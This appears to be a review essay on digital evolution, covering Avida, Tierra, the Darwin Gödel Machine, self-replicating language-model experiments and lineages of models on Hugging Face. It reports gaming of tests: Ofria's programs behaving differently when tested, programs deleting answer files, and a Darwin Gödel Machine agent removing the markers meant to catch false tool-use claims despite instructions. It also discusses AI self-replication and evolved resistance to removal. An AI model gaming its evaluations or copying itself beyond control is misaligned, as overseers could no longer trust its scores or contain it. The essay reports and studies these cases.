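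In the population the researchers examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step in a lineage of mutants, and 18 of those steps had been harmful. The step just before EQU cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried the resulting version. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. This is a documented case of a possibility Harris had raised, that a drop in fitness might be necessary for later success.

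### Programs that played dead

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, also saw programs evolve to behave differently in a test, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes. He was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates and needed to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

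Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Selection had favoured programs that stopped reproducing when they received those inputs. These programs passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but variants then spread that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage and deleting any program that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

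This case weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They said that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, but Ofria's programs, which had no goals, still passed a test meant to remove them. The case fits better with their other argument, that developers would notice a harmful trait as it built up. Ofria did notice, because he was measuring the trait he wanted to suppress, but his first attempt to correct it failed.

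Other programs have exploited flaws in how people scored them. GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution, was once run on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring routine gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results, so the collection doesn't show how often evolution exploits a test.

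### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that can already reproduce, but some researchers have tried to start without one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces this work back to the mathematician Nils Barricelli, whose self-copying structures arose from simple interacting elements, and to Amoeba, a 1996 system in which assembly-like programs evolved.

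In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random 64-byte strings. They used a programming language with ten instructions, in which most byte values do nothing. In each round, their software joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as one program and cut it in two again, without setting any tasks or scoring the results. Instructions and data shared the same memory, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner.

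Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers tagged every byte to find out where the first replicator came from. In most of the set-ups they tried, replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, and they could arise even with random mutation switched off. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that random search also finds self-replicators quickly.

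Replicators also arose in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a minimal language. Replicators are possible there, but the shortest ones people have written are much longer than those in the other languages. Evolution therefore seems more likely to start by chance where a short program can copy itself.

### Copying and problem-solving together

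Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added tasks to a world of this kind in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026). They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the Z80's instruction set. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche its own polynomial to calculate, a formula in *x* that might include squares or cubes. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program needs a loop to calculate most of these.

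In every round, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The software then tests it on three values of *x*. A program that gets all three right is almost certain to interact with another program, though a long running time lowers its chance. One that fails has a 30% chance. The partner is a neighbour in 95% of cases and can otherwise come from any niche. As in *Computational Life*, the software joins the two programs, runs them and separates them. Passing the test only gives a program more opportunities to copy itself, if its code can do so.

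Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve their niche's task. Only copying was essential, because a program that could copy itself soon overwrote one that solved its task but could not copy itself. Among programs that could copy themselves, those that also solved the task had an advantage because they interacted more often.

The tasks also changed how programs reproduced. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. This method took only a few bytes, leaving room for calculation. These compact replicators also withstood mutation better, so they took over even without tasks, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instructions, another compact method evolved. Without tasks, that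 method had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

Penalizing programs for running time led them to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early only during the test. The test put the value of *x* in a particular storage slot, which held zero during interactions, so the slot's value usually distinguished the two situations. Ofria's programs had used a similar clue. The difference was harmless here because the programs still solved the task and only saved time, but it again shows how readily programs can evolve to use a signal that separates testing from normal operation.

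Solving the harder tasks depended on contact between niches. Isolated niches solved only formulas without squares or higher powers, but too much mixing also made success on the harder tasks less likely. With 5% of pairings drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for difficult ones. Cicala and colleagues also gave the entire population one task at a time, with 32 times as many programs per task. Across all these runs, the population solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Giving partial credit for near misses made no significant difference. These results agree with the Avida experiments, in which EQU never evolved when simpler operations went unrewarded.

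The researchers then had the software make exact copies of the programs. The programs no longer needed any bytes for reproduction, and they solved more of the harder tasks, though in less varied ways. Programs therefore don't need to copy themselves to evolve useful abilities, and in this experiment self-copying hindered them. AI models resemble the programs in this second version, since people and ordinary software copy their weights almost perfectly.

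### Evolution under a benchmark

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software the researchers wrote controls reproduction, and a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) largely determines which agents have offspring. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts from one coding agent and repeats four steps.

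1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to be chosen, as are agents with few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, and otherwise the system discards it.

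*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that 80 rounds raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so all the improvement came from changes to the code around it, such as better editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

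The archive let the full system return to older agents, and the lineage of its best agent included two temporary drops in score. In a version that always modified the latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. The gains also carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

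| System | What does the copying | Source of variation | What leads to more offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The program's code or a neighbour's | Random errors | Fast copying with few mistakes |
| Avida | The program's code | Random copying errors | Efficient copying and rewarded logic operations |
| 32-byte programs | The program's code, once it can copy | Random changes and overwriting by other programs | Reliable copying and correct answers |
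| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software outside the agents | Edits by a language model | High scores and few earlier offspring |

The agent that removed the markers meant to catch false claims of tool use reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The best agent that made a real attempt at the problem scored 1.67. The agents had instructions to leave the markers alone, and the developers had hidden the checking code from them. Agents cheated more often when they could see the code.

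This differs from what happened in Avida because a language model that had been given the instructions wrote the edit, so it is weaker evidence about what selection can do without intelligence. But in both systems, selection relied on a measurement that a program could satisfy without having the trait people wanted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a higher score makes an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent.

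### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems have mostly changed what can evolve or how to choose parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, judges agents by their descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, one of the machine's agents, using the model GPT-5, solved 57.0% of the problems in a smaller version of SWE-bench, matching the best agents designed by people.

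The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. It also extended the experiments beyond programming to reviewing research papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The older design did poorly on such tasks unless people customised it, because an agent that is good at reviewing papers, for example, is not necessarily good at rewriting its own code.

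The new agents evolved features such as a lasting memory and records of their own performance. Some of these improvements also helped in fields where the agents had not evolved. But in the main experiments, the agents could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the evaluators evolve. It argues that fixed tests leave earlier systems open to reward hacking and to the judge's biases, and that agents may eventually get nearly perfect scores. A new evaluator replaces an old one only after it is checked against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. Without that check, agents and evaluators could evolve together until the scores meant little. The check is therefore only as good as the supply of reliable answers, which is better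 for mathematics than for honesty or good judgement.

### From tiny programs to large models

Tierra's parasites and Ofria's programs show that programs can evolve to exploit others or pass a test misleadingly without intelligence or intent, given only variation, heredity and a loophole in the rules. This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that such behaviour can evolve in very simple systems, but it does not establish how likely the behaviour is in large AI models, which differ from these programs in several ways.

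One difference is size. Tierra's ancestor contains 400 bits of information, and flipping a single bit can create a parasite. A large language model has billions of weights, and a small random change to one of them usually makes no noticeable difference. Useful variants of these models mostly come from deliberate changes.

Copying errors also limit how long Tierra's programs can grow. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their dominant programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. At Tierra's error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions picks up an average of 0.4 to 1 copying errors each time it reproduces, so many offspring are defective. AI models do not face this limit, because a weights file can be copied exactly even when it is vastly larger.

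The experiments also differ greatly in their number of generations. A single Avida run lasted almost 16,000 generations, while one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in about two weeks. Even if each agent counted as a new generation, matching Avida at that pace would take more than seven years. Faster models would shorten this, but every agent would still have to attempt its test problems.

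Ray confined Tierra's programs to a virtual computer partly because he feared that evolving machine code could become a virus that was hard to eradicate. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, since almost any random change breaks it, so he designed a more forgiving language. The Z80 experiments show that replicators can arise and improve in a real processor's instruction set, but the researchers ran them inside an emulator and kept the rules fixed. In Tierra, the reaper does not adapt to recognise parasites. Outside such worlds, people can patch a weakness, withdraw a model or change a test, as Ofria did.

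Some differences could make AI evolve faster than these programs. Avida's populations needed rewards for simpler operations to reach EQU, because random mutation was very unlikely to assemble all the instructions for it at once. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU themselves, and a language model that edits code can likewise add a complete function in one step. A lack of rewarded intermediate steps would therefore be a weaker barrier to harmful abilities in AI agents than it was to EQU in Avida.

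## Experiments in which language models reproduce

The programs in Tierra and Avida vary because copying introduces errors. A computer that copies a weights file makes almost no mistakes, so a language model that reproduces by copying its own file has offspring identical to itself. These copies can grow in number, but they don't evolve, because selection has no inherited differences to act on.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that AI agents have copied themselves between machines in tests. A year earlier, Black, Stickland and colleagues had judged that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months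 away from spreading across household devices. Such models might take days to double in number, but no one could switch them all off from one place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had engineered its experiment to succeed.

Exact copies of a model could do harm by spreading, but they could not evolve resistance to attempts to remove them. Models could evolve such resistance only if their offspring differed and passed on the differences.

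In November 2026, Arend Hintze, an artificial-life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, compared exact copying with four alternatives in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file |
| Training from a text | The text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
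| Copying and altering the weights | The weights | Random changes made during copying | Copying a file |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days of computing |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One round of fine-tuning |

Hintze tested three routes to reproduction: training from a text, altering the weights, and teaching. Other researchers had already demonstrated exact copying, and no one has tested the remaining route. Hintze is the study's only author. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code and ran the experiments, while Hintze reviewed the code and checked the results.

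### A text that builds its own reader

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine used its description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. A language model normally cannot read its own weights, but it can write, so Hintze gave it a written description, the genome. Software that Hintze calls the box runs the reproduction cycle.

1. The box runs the genome as a program, which sets up a new, untrained network.
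2. The program trains this network on the genome itself, so the network learns to write out the text that built it.
3. The box gives the trained network a fixed opening phrase and records what it writes, one character at a time.
4. The box runs the new text as the genome of the next generation.

Mutations arise in the third step. For each position, the network gives every possible character a probability, and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. A network that has memorised the genome well almost always produces the right character, but now and then the box draws a wrong one. The offspring then learns the text with the error in it. If *e* is the chance of an error at each character and *L* is the length of the genome, and errors are independent, then

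copy fidelity = (1 − *e*)^*L*.

The first genome has 1,791 characters and trains a network of about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies, an error rate of about one in 5,400 characters. All the other offspring failed to develop, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze therefore added about a thousand characters of comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. One mutant with a garbled word in a comment could reproduce. All 20 of its children had the same garbled word, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children, so the population had heredity as well as variation.

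Hintze also asked other models to write a genome that would work in the box. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the eighteen models Hintze ran locally, most of them smaller, succeeded. Models from more than one developer can therefore do this, though it seems to require a fairly capable model.

The box runs the genome, supplies the computing power and reads out the offspring, much as a cell supplies the machinery that a virus needs. Hintze argues, correctly, that no organism reproduces without help from its surroundings. But the box accepts every genome that follows its rules, whereas owners of real computers try to keep such programs out. The experiments can therefore test whether this kind of reproduction permits evolution, but not whether it could spread where people resist it. For safety, the box also cuts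 the programs off from the internet and from one another's files.

### Selection for better copying

The first genome copied itself so accurately that it had little room to improve, so Hintze built one that copied itself less accurately. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, an error rate of about one in 950 characters. This genome contains 48 short lines, called genes, that set the size of the network and how it learns. A mutation that damages a gene can change one of these settings slightly without breaking the program.

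A hundred of these organisms, as Hintze calls them, made up the first generation. Each received the same budget of compute, paid for its own training out of it, and spent the rest on offspring:

number of offspring = (budget − cost of development) ÷ cost per offspring, rounded down.

The budget was 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor's development used 15.6 trillion and each offspring took 1 trillion, so the ancestor could have (40 − 15.6) ÷ 1 = 24.4 offspring, rounded down to 24. On average, about 1.3 of these would be exact copies. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, whether or not they worked.

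This rule nearly wiped out the population. If 5.5% of the offspring are exact copies, a random draw of 100 contains five or six exact copies, plus a few mutants that can still reproduce. In the first three generations after the ancestors, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable, but two mutations then rescued the population.

| Generation | Change | Development cost | Offspring | Exact copies |
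|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the ancestor) | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | A slightly larger network | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | Faster learning | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made development use more resources and left its carrier with three fewer offspring, but it spread because many more of the remaining offspring worked. Both mutations happened when the network left out a line break, which joined two genes and disabled them. By generation 16, copy fidelity had risen to 92%, about one error in 33,000 characters, and all 88 viable organisms descended from the same two mutations.

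No one scored the organisms on a task in this experiment, so selection had no set target, though it took place in a closed environment. Hintze followed only one population under this rule, so it's unclear how often a poor copier would be rescued before it died out.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how much the rule for choosing parents matters. The box chose parents by how quickly they developed and ignored whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that had ruined genes and barely trained its network was chosen as the parent in 99 of the 100 draws. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later. Harris's lineage exponent, which counts descendants over the long run, would have given this mutant the lowest possible score.

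### What selection kept and what drifted

Organisms carry much more than the means to copy themselves. To see what happens to this extra content, Hintze added three kinds of extra text to genomes and followed one lineage of each. At every step, the fittest child tested replaced its parent, even if the child was less fit than the parent.

The first genome carried a short story that the program copied but never used. Selection favoured copying that was accurate and used little computation. Over the run, the computation needed for one copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion operations to 0.0026 trillion. Part of the reduction came from losing the component that lets a language model relate each character to the ones before it. The remaining network stored which character belonged at which position. It was an excellent replicator but hardly a language model any more, so lineages may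 not become more capable as they become fitter.

Meanwhile the story decayed. Words lost letters, the title disappeared, and two deletions shortened the text from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Nothing depended on the story, so selection did not remove copies with errors in it. The shorter versions also took less compute to copy.

The second genome carried 100 general-knowledge questions with answers, and its program trained the network to answer them. This knowledge made no difference to reproduction, and it faded slowly. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines contained errors and the network answered 84 of the questions correctly.

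Only the third genome had a task that counted. It carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A random table gets about 47% of the trials right. The agent has a blind spot and must remember what it saw a moment earlier, so the best possible table without memory gets only 77.5%. The lineage began at 47.5% and reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

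Hintze designed the training so that this genome would vary mainly in its table. The program scrambled a few of the table's 64 letters each time, so the network's predictions became uncertain for the table and nothing else. An offspring's table differed from its parent's in about four letters, while the copying instructions stayed mostly intact. An ordinary search program that altered the table directly, without a language model, improved just as fast. The lineage shows that a language model can carry a text that adapts, but it gives no reason to think that language models adapt better than simpler programs.

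Even in this lineage, the parts not under selection changed. At the second step, a mutation doubled the resources most of the organisms needed to make a copy, and it persisted because selection ignored resource use. Near the end, another mutation left the scrambling routine unable to write three of its twelve letters.

This bears on the hope that breeding AI systems for usefulness would also produce good conduct. In these lineages, a trait lasted only if losing it reduced the number of descendants. In large models that people design and test, traits that nobody selects for would probably not decay in the same way, since developers copy weights exactly and notice when a familiar ability disappears. But the result agrees with Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where accuracy collapsed when the market rewarded only short answers.

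### When the weights themselves mutate

Training a new network in every generation takes a lot of computation. In Hintze's next experiment, each offspring received its parent's weights directly. The parent still wrote out a program, but the program now copied the parent's weights and changed a few of them at random. The child used these altered weights to write its own version of the program. A mistake in writing out the program affected only the organism that made the mistake and how that organism built its child.

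The program also contained a table for the block-catching task, and organisms that did better on the task had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each organism had 10,761 weights, so the highest rate changed about one weight per copy. The ancestor got 50% of the trials right.

| Average number of weights altered per copy | Average score at the end | Best score of any population |
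|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 57% | 65% |
| 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

No population came near the perfect score that the earlier lineage had reached in 107 steps. The copying instructions took up about 70% of the program, so most random weight changes that had any effect damaged reproduction rather than the table. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because this damage built up faster than selection could remove it, a process biologists call mutational meltdown.

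Twelve other populations at that rate survived because of an unexpected two-character change, which arose independently in each. It turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, so the computer skipped it. From then on, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent.

Hintze tried to prevent this by not letting a child reproduce if it was identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either from meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

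### Why selection can end evolution

The populations that stopped mutating did so well because they lost no children to harmful mutations. If mutations make 10% of an ordinary organism's children unable to reproduce, an organism that never mutates grows 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, the non-mutating kind would make up about 66% after fifty generations. It gives up every future improvement, but that doesn't stop it from spreading, because selection acts only on differences among organisms that already exist.

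In a population of 100, 1% is a single organism, which could easily die by chance before its advantage made a difference. This may be part of why only twelve populations went this way.

The same reasoning ought to apply to living things. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced mutation to zero, since most mutations that have an effect are harmful. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists three influences on the mutation rate. Harmful mutations push it down and beneficial ones push it up. The third is the energy and time needed to proofread and repair DNA.

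Another explanation is the geneticist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis. When mutation is already rare, preventing a few more errors brings so little benefit that chance outweighs it, particularly in small populations. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates differ by a factor of a hundred to a thousand between single-celled organisms, which have huge populations, and vertebrates, which have much smaller ones. This fits the hypothesis, though it is less clear whether drift explains the differences among mammals.

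Neither obstacle would stop a computer program. It can copy itself perfectly with no extra effort by leaving out the mutation step. It can also go from frequent mutation to none all at once, which gives an advantage large enough for selection to act on, whereas organisms mostly improve their fidelity gradually. Organisms' mutation rates can still change quickly. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that rates both rose and fell in asexual populations, and that even populations that had lost one of their DNA repair systems evolved lower rates, though not zero.

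Selection can lower the mutation rate too far for long-term adaptation. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured how fast populations in Avida adapted at different mutation rates. The populations adapted fastest at an intermediate rate, but natural selection did not bring them to that rate when the fitness landscape was rugged instead of smooth. Scores in Hintze's experiment also peaked between the extremes, though the differences were small.

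The environment also affects how much mutation selection favors. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation of evolving proteins in which larger mutations became dominant when conditions changed faster or more drastically. Hintze's block-catching task never changed, so a population that stopped evolving kept the performance it had reached. AI models face new competitors every few months, so a lineage of exact copies would soon look outdated. It could still persist on computers where no one compared it with anything newer.

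Hintze's frozen populations, which produced no new designs, are an extreme case of the locked copies in Harris's model. Evolution in these systems seems to require that the parts needed for reproduction are copied exactly while other parts vary. The lineage with the scrambled table met both conditions only because Hintze designed it that way.

### Teaching a real model

All these organisms were tiny, so Hintze then turned to a larger model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It has 0.6 billion weights, which is still very small for a language model. Alibaba had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens of text. A parent cannot put all that text into a genome, because it has no copy of the text and has not memorized it word for word. It can only write new text for its child to learn from.

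Qwen was too small to write a working genome, so Hintze fine-tuned it to reproduce one. When run, the genome had the parent generate a large amount of text on any topic. The genome then trained a new network, with the same design but random weights, to match the probabilities the parent gave each possible next token. At regular intervals, the child also trained on writing out the genome. Hintze compared children trained on different amounts of text, up to about 2 billion tokens.

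The genome passed on well, and much better than the parent's abilities did. Of the 16 offspring texts produced by the child with the most training, 13 were viable and 11 were exact.

| Measure | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that worked | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium tasks that worked | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard tasks that worked | 34% | 0% |
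| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 14.5 | 29 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 29 is like choosing among 29 equally likely options. Hintze also gave both models seven standard tests and calculated how much of the parent's ability the child had recovered:

recovery = (child's score − chance) ÷ (parent's score − chance).

On a test with four choices, guessing gives 25%. If the parent scored 65% and the child 39.4%, the child would have recovered 14.4 of the parent's 40 points above guessing, or 36%. The child's average recovery over the seven tests was also 36%. It recovered 78% on science questions that came with a supporting passage and nothing on the hardest science questions.

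The child model kept half of the facts that the parent was surest of and about a quarter of the others. It also agreed with the parent most often on text like the parent's own writing. Hintze notes that earlier research had found that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output, the models first lose rare content and eventually collapse, unless people keep adding real data.

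Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose that a fact appears on average three times in the text from which a child learns, and that the child later mentions it as often as it saw it. There is about a 5% chance that the fact doesn't appear at all, in which case no later generation can recover it. Over more generations, the number of mentions varies randomly and can reach zero. The fact would be gone in about 39% of lineages by the fifth generation and about 60% by the tenth. This drift in knowledge can remove even useful facts. Hintze's method should lose less than this calculation suggests, because the child learns from all the probabilities the parent assigns, including those for words the parent never wrote.

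Some of the loss in the experiment also came from short training, since the child saw about 1/15,000 as much text as Qwen's developers had used. Hintze extended the curves to estimate what further training would achieve. The best-fitting curve for recovery levels off at about 41%, which would mean that even unlimited teaching would leave the child far behind, but a straight line fits the data equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap more computing would close.

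It also provides little evidence about later generations. A genome written by one of the children did train a grandchild, but on much less text, and none of the grandchild's offspring were viable, so the real model did not found a lasting lineage. Hintze expects every further generation to lose more.

Time and money are further barriers. Producing the child in the table took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, for $100 to $200, or three days on a gaming graphics card. A child trained on 10 billion tokens might have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge, but it would take 10 to 16 days to produce. A generation of 100 such children would take one graphics card about four and a half years. Companies have far more hardware, but they can copy a model exactly in minutes and have no reason to train its replacement from scratch in this way.

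A model that can reproduce by teaching may be too small to work out how to do it. The smallest model that wrote a working genome for the box had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on a path to reproducing this way for now. Hintze is more concerned about tiny special-purpose replicators, because they need little enough compute to evolve today and selection might make them good at something harmful, such as exploiting a security weakness. The block-catching lineage supports this concern only in part, since its task had an exact score that the box could calculate instantly.

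### The untested route

Copying a model's weights and then fine-tuning the copy would avoid most of these problems. The offspring would keep nearly everything its parent had learned, and fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch. Variation would come from the training texts. A parent would pass on its collection of texts along with its weights, each offspring would alter the collection a little, and those with better collections would leave more descendants. Damage to a few texts would rarely destroy the ability to reproduce, unlike damage to a program.

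According to Hintze, other researchers have built parts of this. Some models write their own fine-tuning material and learn from it, and in some experiments populations of models merge and mutate. Hintze knows of no system in which the training texts themselves are inherited, varied and selected. People already do something similar when they publish fine-tuned descendants of open-weight models, but they decide what each model learns.

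Hintze calls this route Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, but it could still meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.

There would still be pressure towards exact copying. Under Hintze's offspring rule, suppose a model has a budget of 40 units and each copy uses 1. A model that copies itself exactly has 40 offspring. One that first uses 10 units on fine-tuning has 30, so each of them must leave at least a third more descendants than each exact copy to keep up. Fine-tuning that brought smaller gains, or did harm as often as good, would lose to exact copying. In a market, fine-tuning could win instead, because customers might pay for the improvement.

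Variation can occur without changes to a model's weights. *personality self replicators*, an Alignment Forum post, notes that some agents are defined by a few small text files and use an outside language model to do their thinking. These agents could reproduce by copying the files, and later copies would inherit any edits. The post considers this unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but warns that once such agents were spreading, evolution could quickly make the problem worse.

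Anthropic's tests included a simple form of inheritance through text, in which small models could leave notes for the copies that came after them. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded at one task 45% of the time, and some later generations as much as 84%. This improvement doesn't require selection, because later copies could use what earlier ones had written. It would belong to the transmission term in the Price equation. But if some notes helped the copies that used them spread more than other notes did, selection could act on the notes while the weights stayed the same.

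## Family trees of published models

The route Hintze left untested has an everyday counterpart on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, where people publish fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, often noting which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these notes to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. People publish these models for others to use, unlike the small programs in Tierra or Hintze's box. But no one held conditions constant, so it is much easier to see that a trait has spread than to see why.

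### Parents, offspring and siblings

Each model on Hugging Face has metadata that records its licence, languages, task and other properties. One kind of tag identifies a model's parent and how the model was derived from it, and Laufer and colleagues treated each of these tags as a link between parent and child. One of their smaller trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct offspring were quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and none of these had offspring. The other five were fine-tunes, and all later generations descended from two of them.

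To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the text of the metadata, not the weights. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one per term, with higher values for terms that few other models use. For two lists *a* and *b*,

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the square root of *a* · *a*. The result is 1 if two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. If each has four equally weighted terms and three of them match, the similarity is 3 ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.75.

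Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, which is what heredity would produce. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, and random mutation should do the opposite. If each child changes two of its parent's ten traits at random, it differs from its parent in two traits but from a sibling in about 3.6 on average. If all the children instead change the same two traits in the same way, they are identical to one another but still differ from the parent in two traits. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes models quickly and in similar directions.

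Some of the likeness between siblings may come from record-keeping. Siblings share a tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks, so including that tag in the comparison would make siblings look more alike. Software also fills in much of the description automatically. *LLM DNA* (2025) provides better evidence that families share more than labels. It built a tree from models' behavior and, without using release dates, generally recovered the known history, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, two generations of Meta's open-weight models.

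### Licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of models had a different licence from their parent. 84% of these changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, mostly from restrictive to more permissive. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models bans some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include its terms. When derived models dropped this licence, the most common replacements were the MIT and Apache licences, which have no such provisions, so some of these models may have broken the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. The changes could also come from carelessness, if developers accept the licence a template suggests.

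The trend in languages is just as clear, with base models often listing many and their fine-tunes listing one or a few, usually including English. A model trained further on English customer service may still answer in French, so a shorter list doesn't prove that the fine-tune lost the other languages. A parent's model card, the page describing what the model does and how to use it, is also about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards that mention automatic generation.

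Laufer and colleagues call these trends drifts, although biologists mostly use that word for random change. They suggest that pressures from the market or from developers' habits cause them. Such pressures need not work through selection. Suppose that half of all models have a restrictive licence, half have a permissive one, and every model has the same number of offspring. If 15% of the restrictive models' offspring switch to a permissive licence and none switch back, the permissive share rises from 50% to 57.5% in one generation. In the Price equation, all of this change counts as transmission. Selection would produce the same rise if no offspring switched but permissive models had about 35% more offspring. Comparing parents with their children shows how often licences switch. To detect selection, researchers would also have to count how many offspring the models with each licence leave.

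### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 2.56 million models. One lineage in the paper starts with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. Alibaba fine-tuned it to follow instructions and published the result as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model's many offspring include a quantized copy by a user called bartowski and Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B. Eagle2.5-8B also descends from SigLIP 2, a Google model that processes images.

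| Way of descending | What the new model inherits | Nearest biological process | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the parent's weights, then altered by training | Asexual reproduction | Developers choose the direction of change |
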